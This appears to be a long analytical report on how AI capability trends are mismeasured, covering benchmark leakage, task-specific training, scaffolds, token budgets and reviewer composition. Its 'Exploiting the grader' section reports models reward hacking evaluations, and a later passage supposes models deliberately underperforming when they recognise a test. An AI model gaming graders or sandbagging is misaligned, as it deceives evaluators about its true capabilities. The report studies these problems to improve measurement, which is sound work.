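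On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Baidu's model recited 96% of the test and Xiaomi's 74%, while DeepSeek's recited 9% and Tencent's 7%. When researchers marked every recited question wrong across 20 benchmarks, Baidu's model lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. Xiaomi's lost 5.0 points, and the other two lost 1.5 or less.

This correction is deliberately harsh, since a model may be able to solve a question it has also memorized. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the correction cut the Baidu model's score from 91% to 17%. But the model correctly answered about 86% of the questions it had not recited, so the real inflation may be much smaller than 74 points. The model may also have trained on those questions without reciting them.

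The comparison shows large differences between developers rather than growth over time. These differences still matter for trends that follow the best score at each date, because leaked answers help a model set the record.

Better evidence of growth comes from two successive models, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Schaeffer and Räuker, checking whether the models stated grading rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents. One task asks for a four-part harmonization in the style of a Bach chorale and specifies no vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Across 66 tasks, it stated hidden rules on 34 when asked for its instructions, compared with 6 for K3. While solving tasks normally, it stated them on 9 of 63, compared with 1 for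 K3. These counts, made by an automatic judge, show that exposure rose sharply from one model to the next, but not how many points the knowledge was worth.

K3.1 Pro scored 84% on 89 familiar programming tasks but 68% after small changes to the requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 76% to 63%. These drops don't show that the measurement error changed over time, because the changes may have made the tasks harder and no older model was tested on both versions.

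There is less evidence about longer periods. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found contamination increasing over time, and adds that larger models memorize more text verbatim. The same leaked data would then inflate a large model's score more than a small one's.

#### Reworded questions and fresh questions

Developers try to filter test questions out of their training data, but the filters mostly look for matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for questions with the same content as test questions but different wording. It found these duplicates for at least 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.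 No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

They then trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 5% of which were reworded questions from one half of a reasoning test. On the other half, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher than models trained on clean data (though in one case, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse). Discarding the leaked questions would therefore not have removed the inflation. Reworded questions barely helped on a test of logic puzzles, however. Spiesberger and colleagues expect duplicates of fixed tests to become more common as training data grows, but they didn't measure this over time.

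Another way to look for leaks is to compare a model's results on material published before and after its training data ends. A drop on the newer material suggests that the model has memorized some of the older material. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that this drop depends on how the questions are written. The researchers had an AI model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on math and physics papers, and eight models scored about two points better on average on problems from the newer papers. But when the researchers blanked out words in the papers' abstracts instead, the three models tested scored 0.7 to 2.3 points worse on the newer ones. Rewriting the problems in a coding benchmark also removed a drop that earlier researchers had found. A steady score on newly written questions is therefore weak evidence that nothing leaked, because rewriting may stop a model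 from recognizing what it has memorized.

### Training on the same kind of task

Fresh questions can't reveal that a model has practiced the type of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect in 56 base models released up to 2024. They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices such as mixing question-and-answer data into early training. Newer models usually have more computing behind them, so the researchers fitted

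accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r,

where C is the computing used in training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, r is the accuracy of guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is the newer models' lead at equal computing.

The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on relevant tasks, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions or 600,000 math problems, and measured the lead again.

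| Test | Newer models' lead (points) | Remaining gap after equal training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K (school math) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| ARC Challenge, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

Older models gained much more from the extra training than newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already received similar training. As a check, the researchers gave the training to only some of the older models. Those models then led the other older models by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, but the leads disappeared once the others received the training too.

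Memorized answers probably don't explain newer models' lead on the knowledge tests. ARC and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it assigns the highest probability, without listing the options. Newer models had no significant lead in that format, and one appeared only when the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. On MMLU, the lead disappeared when the researchers removed the list of options. Newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests but had not necessarily gained knowledge.

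The adjustment reduced measured progress since November 2023 by about a factor of six. That figure concerns accuracy at a given amount of computing, and the adjustment doesn't remove the progress developers made by using more computing. The 600,000 math problems may also have taught the older models real mathematics, in which case equal scores afterwards don't prove that the models were equally able before.

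In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) reduced that risk by using almost no teaching material. They trained each model on one solved example, then on the test's own questions without the answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In published results, math-trained versions of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had the same preparation, that lead almost disappeared. One version, which had learned from the output of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead on every test, so some of the improvement was real. These models are small and may not represent the strongest ones.

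METR's suite may have a similar problem. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' horizons lay between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks. METR publishes short descriptions of its tasks, and many in this range are cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which developers also train models on. A developer could raise its models' horizons by training on more tasks like these, even unintentionally. The post's author came to see this overlap as a greater risk than METR's choice of curve. A co-author of METR's original paper agreed that the number and mix of tasks were among the main reasons people over-interpret time horizons.

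Whether training aimed at the test counts as measurement error depends on what the horizon is supposed to measure. If training on cybersecurity contests makes models better at cybersecurity, the horizon accurately measures their cybersecurity ability. It is still wrong as a measure of general AI ability, and the measured rate of progress will be too high if developers concentrate more on the tested topics each year. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organizers didn't ban and which became a normal way to prepare.

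### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, tests whether models can fix 500 real problems in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress.

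Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious faults in 59% of them. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem description didn't give, and others checked features that it didn't include. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved legitimately and the rest were sound, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%.

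Leaks, by contrast, raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, equal to six points on the benchmark. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the problem description didn't explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned about the setting from the software's release notes during training. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized material. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the wording for some problems.

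OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark. The evidence for exposure is strong, but it comes from questioning only recent models, so it can't show how fast exposure had grown. The benchmark's faulty tests also lower the scores of the strongest models most, which makes progress look too slow. It is unclear which error was larger. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

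OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, for which the same questioning found fewer and milder leaks. Switching to a cleaner test can create a false slowdown because it removes inflation that had built up in earlier scores. In the 24-month example, suppose leaks inflate horizons by a factor that grows from 1 to 2, so that the last model has a true horizon of 16 hours and a measured one of 32. Evaluators then switch to a test with no leaks, which correctly measures a horizon of 64 hours a year later. The chart shows one doubling that year instead of two, and the doubling time appears to lengthen from 4.8 months to 12. Running both tests on the same models would reveal the discrepancy, although joining the two series creates other problems.

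### METR's public and private tasks

Comparing public tasks with private ones is a more direct check for leaks. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in its enlarged suite with their solutions, including all five from RE-Bench, and asked people not to train on them. Excluding these tasks usually moved the 50% horizon up or down by 5% to 10%. A 10% change is about a seventh of a doubling, which is negligible in a trend covering several years.

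Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception. Its horizon fell 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. If the older model's horizon stayed about the same, the gain from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would shrink from 1.3 doublings to roughly 0.6.

Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in none, a quarter, a quarter and half of its attempts at four RE-Bench tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% of its attempts at one of them and in every attempt at the other three. Memorized solutions could produce that pattern, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's own simple checks found no sign of memorization. RE-Bench tasks reward making a program faster or more accurate step by step, and Opus 4.6 is also unusually good at that kind of work outside RE-Bench.

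Removing the public tasks also changes what the suite measures, because it takes out every RE-Bench task. METR suspects the fall mostly reflects noise from having so few long tasks. A fairer test would compare the public tasks with private ones of the same kind and length.

For earlier models, the comparison is good evidence that memorized answers have not driven METR's trend. It provides little evidence about the effect of training on similar tasks, because such training would help with both private and public tasks.

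### Exploiting the grader

Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a model from attacking the scoring program. AI agents can write and run code, and NIST, the US standards agency, warns that this gives them many unintended ways to pass a test. Evaluators call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way that the test's designers didn't intend. (An honest solution can also pass the grader and still fail human review, which is a different problem.)

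METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reported many examples of reward hacking by OpenAI's o3, and similar behavior by o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One of METR's methods was to manually review RE-Bench runs with suspiciously high scores, which can miss cheating that produces an ordinary score. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it changed or removed some tasks partly because they were easy to reward-hack.

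By mid-2026, how cheating was scored could matter more than all the other choices in the analysis. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), METR's June evaluation gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is outside the range METR considers reliable for its test. The two figures differ by at least 4.6 doublings, or more than 16 months of progress at a doubling time of 3.6 months.

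Counting detected cheating as failure is the more cautious rule, but it underestimates models that cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. If a model could solve 60% of tasks of a given length but cheats on a quarter of them, it scores 45%. With a β of 1, that cuts its measured horizon almost in half. The trend would then depend partly on how inclined each model is to cheat, which can change from one release to the next. Discarding runs with cheating doesn't solve this, because models may cheat mostly on tasks they can't do, and the remaining tasks would then be too easy.

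Whichever rule evaluators choose, they need to apply it to every model in the series. Suppose counting cheating as success would double every horizon in the 24-month example. Either rule gives the correct doubling time of six months if it covers the whole period. But if evaluators count cheating as success for the first 12 months and as failure afterwards, the fitted doubling time becomes 9.6 months. Improvements in detecting cheating can distort the trend in the same way even if the rule stays the same, so evaluators need to keep the records of old runs and recheck them with the new methods.

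## Changes in how hard evaluators try to get good performance

Evaluators have let models use more tokens over time. Tokens are the fragments of words that models read and write. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual token budget for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 100,000 to a million. Whether such a change distorts a trend depends on which of two quantities the trend is meant to track.

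### Fixed effort and best available performance

Let y(m, e) be the measured capability of model m, in doublings of its time horizon, when evaluators test it with effort e, which includes the scaffold, budget and retries. Fixed-effort capability is y(m, e₀), with the same e₀ for every model. Best available performance is the highest result anyone could get at a given date with the models and tools then available.

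If effort rises over the series to e_t at date t, each result has two parts:

y(m, e_t) = y(m, e₀) + [y(m, e_t) − y(m, e₀)].

The bracketed term is the gain from extra effort. This gain is a bias that changes over time when measuring fixed-effort capability, but it is part of what should be measured when the target is best available performance. If better scaffolds gradually add a fifth doubling to the four in the 24-month example, the measured doubling time of 4.8 months is correct for best available performance, while the fixed-effort doubling time is still six months.

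A July review of capability measures by METR (2026) distinguishes a model's score at fixed spending from its score at a "practical plateau", where further spending adds little. The plateau is a workable stand-in for best available performance, and Kwa and colleagues aimed for it in 2025. But some models keep improving at every budget tested, so their best performance depends on how much someone is willing to pay.

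### Better scaffolds for newer models

If evaluators tune their tools only for the latest models, progress looks faster than it would at fixed effort. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavier elicitation. Under METR's formula with a β of 1, a gain of that size makes the time horizon 3.3 times as long. That is 1.7 doublings, or a year of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

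Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA, a test of general office-assistant work such as searching the web and reading files. One scaffold, ReAct, was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The other two made the model plan first. Starace had predicted that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, but the results went against this. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's by 6. The 28-point figure excludes runs affected by a software defect, and counting them as failures halves it. ReAct also came with a different web browsing tool, which may account for some of the difference.

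Other comparisons found smaller effects. METR (2026) tested in February whether its general-purpose scaffolds were holding models back. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, which the developers had optimized for their own models. When METR resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe, a METR scaffold that proposes several actions and carries out the best-rated one, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. According to *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, the choice of scaffold changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, but success rates by no more than eight percentage points.

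On coding tasks, the choice between well-built scaffolds may affect the cost much more than the score. But these experiments used recent models. To measure how much of the trend since 2019 is due to better scaffolds, an analyst would need runs of old models in new scaffolds and new models in old ones, and hardly any exist.

### The CurveShift study

In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this gap while studying a pattern in METR's data. Before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, success rates rose fastest on tasks that take people one to four minutes. Afterwards they rose fastest on tasks of 15 minutes to an hour, and progress on tasks of more than four hours went from almost none to rapid. Models seemed to be improving in a new way that favored hard tasks.

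Meng and colleagues checked whether one steadily spreading improvement could produce the same pattern. They used the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory:

logit(p) = θ − b,

where θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. They call a rise in θ a change of "level", and a change in how success depends on difficulty a change of "shape". Their "level" therefore means overall ability. When they call most of the trend a "level artifact", they mean that rising ability produced it, not that the tests exaggerated every result.

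The table gives the yearly gain in success rates, in percentage points, and the gain that the Rasch model predicts.

| Human time | Before September 2024 | After | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 10 | about 0 | 2 |
| 1–4 minutes | 18 | 17 | 31 |
| 4–15 minutes | 12 | 22 | 29 |
| 15–60 minutes | 6 | 37 | 39 |
| 1–4 hours | 3.5 | 27 | 26 |
| Over 4 hours | 0.3 | 21 | 13 |

Most of the shift follows from the S-curve. If ability rises by one logit, a 2% success rate becomes 5%, a 50% rate becomes 73%, and a 98% rate becomes 99%. Success rates always rise fastest on tasks that models complete about half the time, and those tasks get longer as ability rises. The prediction is rough for some task lengths, such as one to four minutes, but it is right about which range of lengths improves fastest.

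On tasks longer than four hours, models improved by eight points a year more than predicted. The extra improvement could come from the models or from their scaffolds. Only one later model attempted these tasks in a scaffold that evaluators had also used for earlier models, and it wasn't a reasoning model. Because models and scaffolds almost always change together, no statistical adjustment can separate their effects.

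Meng and colleagues therefore turned to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems that models answer directly, without a scaffold. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems, which people had labeled as easy, medium or hard before any model attempted them. The analysis had three steps:

1. They estimated each model's ability from the easy and medium problems alone.
2. Holding those abilities fixed, they fitted the results on the 350 hard problems with logit(p) = αθ + c + δN. Here c is a constant for each problem, and N is 1 for models released after the September 2024 cutoff and 0 for earlier ones. The number δ is the newer models' extra success on hard problems, beyond what their ability predicts.
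3. They repeated the fit with α, which controls how strongly success on hard problems depends on ability, set to 0.55, 0.83 and 1. The data could not determine α and δ together.

The extra success was 1.35, 0.74 and 0.40 logits respectively. Meng and colleagues chose the smallest as their main result. It raises the success rate on a typical hard problem from about 18% to 25%. Its 95% confidence interval, from resampling the problems, is 0.16 to 0.67 logits. The effect would disappear only if α were above about 1.22, and their best estimate of α is 0.83.

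The effect depends heavily on OpenAI's 18 models. Without them, the estimate falls from 0.45 to 0.15 logits (both before a small correction for bias). When Meng and colleagues resampled whole families of models instead of problems, the interval included zero. Leaked answers probably don't explain the effect, because it grew to 0.67 logits when the researchers kept only problems published after each model's release.

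So at least some of the extra gain on hard problems probably comes from the models themselves. We still don't know how much scaffolds have added to METR's trend, because contest problems don't require hours of independent work. LiveCodeBench doesn't hold effort fixed either, because reasoning models' scores include the benefit of the extra computing they use to work through a problem at length before answering. The study also can't show whether progress has accelerated, because the Rasch model allows ability to rise at any speed.

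### Budgets that are too small for newer models

A fixed budget can cause the opposite error. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks at an 80% success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI gives every model the same simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable. In February 2026, AISI estimated that time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend under the same cap, so more generous testing can't explain their results.

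AISI acknowledges that the cap makes recent models look weaker than they are. It keeps the cap partly because, without it, the models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. AISI's later *More compute, more capability* estimated that, for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

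The table shows how this can happen. The newer model's figures are AISI's rough estimates for the strongest models, and the older model's are invented for illustration.

| Tokens per task | Older model's horizon | Newer model's horizon | Measured progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million for both | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 3.0 doublings |
| 50 million for both | 30 minutes | 14 hours | 4.8 doublings |
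| 2.5 million, then 50 million | 15 minutes | 14 hours | 5.8 doublings |

The first two rows both measure progress at fixed effort, but their rates differ by 60% because the larger budget helps the newer model more. The fixed-effort rate therefore depends on the level of effort chosen. The last row mixes the budgets and gives a faster rate than either of the first two.

The exact size of AISI's effect is uncertain. The longest task in its suite takes a person about 12 hours, so a horizon of 14 hours at 80% success is an extrapolation. The direction is more secure, because there is a clear reason for it. On both AISI's tasks and METR's, the fewest tokens any model needed to solve a task rose roughly as

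tokens = k × tᵍ,

where t is the human time, k is a constant and g is between 0.7 and 1. A cap of X tokens then rules out tasks longer than (X/k)^(1/g), however able the model is. A weak model fails long before it reaches that length, so the cap lowers its score less. Strong models run into it. In one AISI test, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

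AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, also found that larger token budgets helped models released in November 2025 more than earlier ones, though both gained. The newer models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

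#### Results outside cybersecurity

McFadyen and colleagues at AISI extended the comparison to other fields. They ran three successive Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) in the same ReAct-style scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times. In half of those attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and it could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level typical of published evaluations.

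| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Raised to | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

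Larger budgets helped little on the software benchmarks, mainly because their usual budgets were already large. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving, although the experiment included only 12 of its problems. On every benchmark that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed for this, newer models could solve a larger share of the tasks, and on most they also succeeded more consistently. Token savings were less widespread. A small budget can therefore hide much of a new model's improvement.

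These scores count an attempt as a success if any of its answers was right, which overstates the performance of a model that can't tell which of its answers is best. Two evaluations with the same token budget can still differ in effort, for example in whether they tell the model if its answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it.

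METR's series seems to have avoided the problem, at least until early 2026. In its February experiment, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the horizon barely changed. But a budget that is ample for eight-hour tasks may be too small for 80-hour tasks, which need ten times as many tokens if g is 1.

### Rising cost per run

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why the cost of running a model can rise. The tasks may be larger, or evaluators may be spending more for each hour of human work the model replaces. Only the second means they are trying harder. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour and a model completes a one-hour task for $5. If its successor completes a ten-hour task for $50, the cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of what the person would charge.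 If the successor instead needs $50 for a task that takes a person one or two hours, performance has improved partly because of higher spending per hour of work replaced. Gains from that higher spending run out once the model costs as much as a person.

Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its charts illustrate the distinction with made-up data, so they don't test this. Costs remain low. The average run at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. In the AXRP interview, Rein estimated that running long tasks under METR's 8-million-token limit was at least ten times cheaper than hiring a qualified person.

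An evaluator can hold effort fixed in tokens, in dollars, or as a share of human cost, and the choice can change the measured rate of progress. In AISI's estimates for the strongest models, using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon seven times as long, so each doubling of the token budget added about 0.65 doublings of the horizon. If the price of a token halved every year and all models gained this much from extra tokens, a fixed dollar budget would add 1.3 doublings over the 24-month example. The measured doubling time would then be 4.5 months, compared with six months at a fixed number of tokens. A budget set as a share of human cost grows with the length of the task, so it doesn't cut off long tasks first.

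Best available performance depends partly on how much people spend to get it. METR's July review quotes a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that a given level of capability becomes much cheaper over time, while the best performance keeps requiring more money. Epoch AI made the first point in reply to Ord, who had argued that high running costs would persist. But falling prices for existing capabilities don't guarantee that future records will be affordable. Anyone who extends a trend in best available performance is assuming that spending will keep rising as it has. If spending stops rising, the trend will slow towards the rate of improvement at fixed effort, even if models improve as fast as before.

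METR's review also describes the expenditure horizon, a measure that avoids choosing a single budget. It is the largest budget at which a model does at least as well as a person given the same amount of money. It has no finite value once models outperform people at every budget, and it becomes unstable when extra money helps models and people about equally.

### Rerunning old models with new tools

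The most direct remedy is to retest old models with the new scaffold and budget, as METR did for some models when it changed its testing software. Ideally, evaluators would run the old and new models with both sets of tools. If the new tools add the same number of doublings to each, the old series needs only a constant correction. If they help the new model more, as AISI found with larger budgets, a constant correction won't work, and evaluators should report the rate of progress at each level of effort. The original results are still worth keeping because they record what evaluators could get from each model when it was new.

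One run with a large budget can often replace several runs with smaller ones. Evaluators can record when the model solves each task, then estimate its score under a smaller budget by counting any success past that limit as a failure. METR and AISI have both done this. The method assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the smaller budget. That is doubtful if the scaffold tells the model how many tokens remain, because a model with few left may hurry or submit an unfinished answer.

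Many reruns are no longer possible. Meng and colleagues point out that developers have withdrawn access to the leading models from before September 2024, so nobody can test them on a new benchmark. Other models are still available but can't use modern tools. Rein said that GPT-2 fails completely in the loop METR uses for recent models. For the simplest multiple-choice tasks, evaluators can instead compare the probabilities GPT-2 assigns to the possible answers, but this doesn't work for longer tasks.

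Using the same scaffold for every model isn't always fair, either. In METR's preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so either choice would have favored one of them. Newer scaffolds may also suit newer models better. It is fairer to try the same few scaffolds on every model, with the same amount of tuning, and use the one that works best for each. Evaluators should choose that scaffold on one set of tasks and report the model's score on another, or lucky runs will inflate the score.

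More effort from evaluators may not help if a model recognizes that it is being tested and deliberately holds back. If newer models did this more often, measured progress would be slower than actual progress.

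## Changes in the mix of tasks, raters, participants and models

A trend can be wrong even if no individual error changes. Suppose one reviewer always scores an AI system ten points too low and another is always accurate. If the strict reviewer does none of the scoring this year and half of it next year, the average falls by five points even though the system is the same. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in what is being averaged. NAEP's panel suggested that a rise in dropouts might have lifted the 1984 reading scores in this way.

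Let sᵢ be the share of the results that come from source i, and bᵢ the constant bias of that source. Leaving noise aside, the change between two dates is

measured change = true change + Σ (change in sᵢ) × bᵢ.

A source can be a reviewer, a type of task, a group of participants or a kind of model. If the shares stay fixed, the sum of each source's bias times the change in its share is zero, however large the biases are. The shares always add up to one, so their changes add up to zero, and adding the same amount to every bias therefore leaves the sum unchanged. Only the differences between the biases matter, and evaluators can often measure those without knowing which source is right.

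### A stricter reviewer hides an AI agent's improvement

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates by video for the recruitment company micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recordings from March to August 2026, in 14 batches. They checked nine aspects of each interview, such as its structure, the delays before the agent spoke, and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. The researchers averaged the nine into an index expressed in standard deviations.

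Reviewer A worked almost alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and began scoring about half of each batch. On the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. By 10 August, B was scoring 112 of the 260 recordings in a batch, or 43%. The formula gives a composition effect of 0.43 × (−0.79), or −0.34. Between 9 May and 10 August, the agent improved by 0.48 on a consistent scale, but the raw average rose by 0.13.

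Over the five months, the raw trend was 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the reviewers raised it to 0.102. A manager who saw only the raw averages would have concluded that the engineering work in that period had made no difference.

The same change of staff had the opposite effect on the rate of critical failures, such as dropped sessions, because B flagged fewer of them despite being stricter on the index. The raw rate fell by 1.16 percentage points a month. After adjustment, it fell by 0.78 points a month, a decline small enough to be noise. B's strictness also varied within the index, from 1.40 standard deviations on delays to 0.13 on the structure of the conversation. Subtracting one number from all of B's scores would therefore have left errors in most of the nine aspects.

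### Why overlapping reviewers make the correction possible

Zhang and Esposito treat each score as a sum:

score = state of the agent in that batch + severity of the reviewer + noise.

Two reviewers who score the same batch are judging the same agent, so the gap between their average scores estimates how much more severe one is than the other. The change in a reviewer's average from one batch to another estimates how much the agent changed. Together, these comparisons separate changes in the agent from differences between reviewers, even if no reviewer scores every batch, as long as shared batches link all the reviewers. Labor economists use the same reasoning to separate the effects of workers and employers on wages, with people who change jobs as the links.

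If B had replaced A on 21 May, the average would have dropped by about 0.79, more than the agent's improvement of 0.53 over the whole period. With no overlap, the firm could not have told whether the change of reviewer or the agent caused the drop. Even with overlap, it can't tell whether A or B is right about the agent's level, but the trend is the same on either scale.

The correction depends on four assumptions:

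- **Fair assignment.** Neither reviewer gets easier interviews than the other within a batch. Zhang and Esposito could check this only indirectly, through the stability of the gap between the two.
- **Constant severity.** The gap ranged from 0.53 to 0.90 standard deviations over nine batches, more than chance would explain, but it showed no trend. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, give a trend of 0.124 a month.
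- **Stable shared standards.** If both reviewers had gradually become more lenient, the agent would appear to improve. Nothing in the scores can rule this out.
- **Comparable interviews.** The company's records show that software jobs rose from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May, and that referrals fell from 79% of applicants for April's postings to 44% for August's.

The last two assumptions concern changes that affect both reviewers alike, so more overlap wouldn't help. Zhang and Esposito looked for evidence that didn't depend on the reviewers. They found that support tickets about interviews had fallen by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues. This supports the direction of the trend but not its size, since only some candidates complain.

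Many AI tests now use another AI model as the grader, and a new version of the grader is in effect a new reviewer. As with any new reviewer, evaluators need to have the old and new versions score some of the same answers, then estimate the gap between their scores before interpreting the trend.

### Fixed baskets and chained indexes

Price statisticians face this problem with products. A fixed-basket index compares the prices of the same goods today and in a base period, so the mix can't change. But shops drop old products and add new ones, and after a few years little of the basket is left. A fixed basket can also miss most of the price change. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price of using AI models fell by about 10% a year when the same models were followed from month to month, but by about 52% a year after adjusting for the quality of the models on sale.

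A chained index compares each period with the one before, using the products on sale in both, and multiplies the results together. This keeps the basket up to date but introduces a new possible source of error.

Suppose two brands of toilet paper cost $2 a pack and each accounts for half of spending. Brand A drops to $1 for a week, and shoppers stock up, buying 100 packs of A and 10 of B. The following week A costs $2 again. If the index weights each price change by the previous period's spending, the steps are:

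1. A's price halves with a weight of one half, so the index falls from 1 to 0.75.
2. During the sale, A takes $100 of the $120 that shoppers spend. Its price then doubles with a weight of five-sixths, which multiplies the index by 1.83.
3. The index ends at 1.375, a rise of 37.5%, although every price is back where it started.

This is called chain drift, and it arises because the weights change together with the prices. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, measured it in checkout records from over 100 Australian supermarkets, covering 65 weeks and 19 product categories. When they linked an index of this type quarter by quarter, it rose 6.7% for toilet paper over the period. When they linked it week by week, it rose 11,855%.

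A Fisher index is the geometric mean of two indexes, one using the earlier period's weights and one using the later period's. It drifts much less, but it tends to drift downwards because shoppers who have stocked up buy less than usual when the price goes back up. The Fisher index for toilet paper rose 0.4% with quarterly links and fell 20% with weekly ones. In the version published in 2011, the choice of interval changed such indexes by 0.28% to 29.73%, depending on the category.

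To test for chain drift, a statistician adds one more link directly from the last period back to the first, then multiplies all the links together. The product should be 1. In the toilet-paper example, a direct comparison of the last week with the first shows no change, so the added link is 1 and the product remains 1.375.

Ivancic and colleagues proposed a method that statisticians had developed to compare price levels between countries. To compare periods j and k, it goes through every available period l in turn and takes the geometric mean of the results:

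index between j and k = [Π (Pⱼₗ/Pₖₗ)]^(1/M),

where Pⱼₗ is the Fisher index between periods j and l, and M is the number of periods. Any chain of these comparisons gives the same answer as the direct one, so there is no chain drift. The disadvantage is that each new month changes all the earlier comparisons. By tradition, governments don't revise consumer price indexes, so Ivancic and colleagues suggested calculating the method over a moving window of 13 months and using only the latest monthly change.

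### Joining benchmarks with anchors

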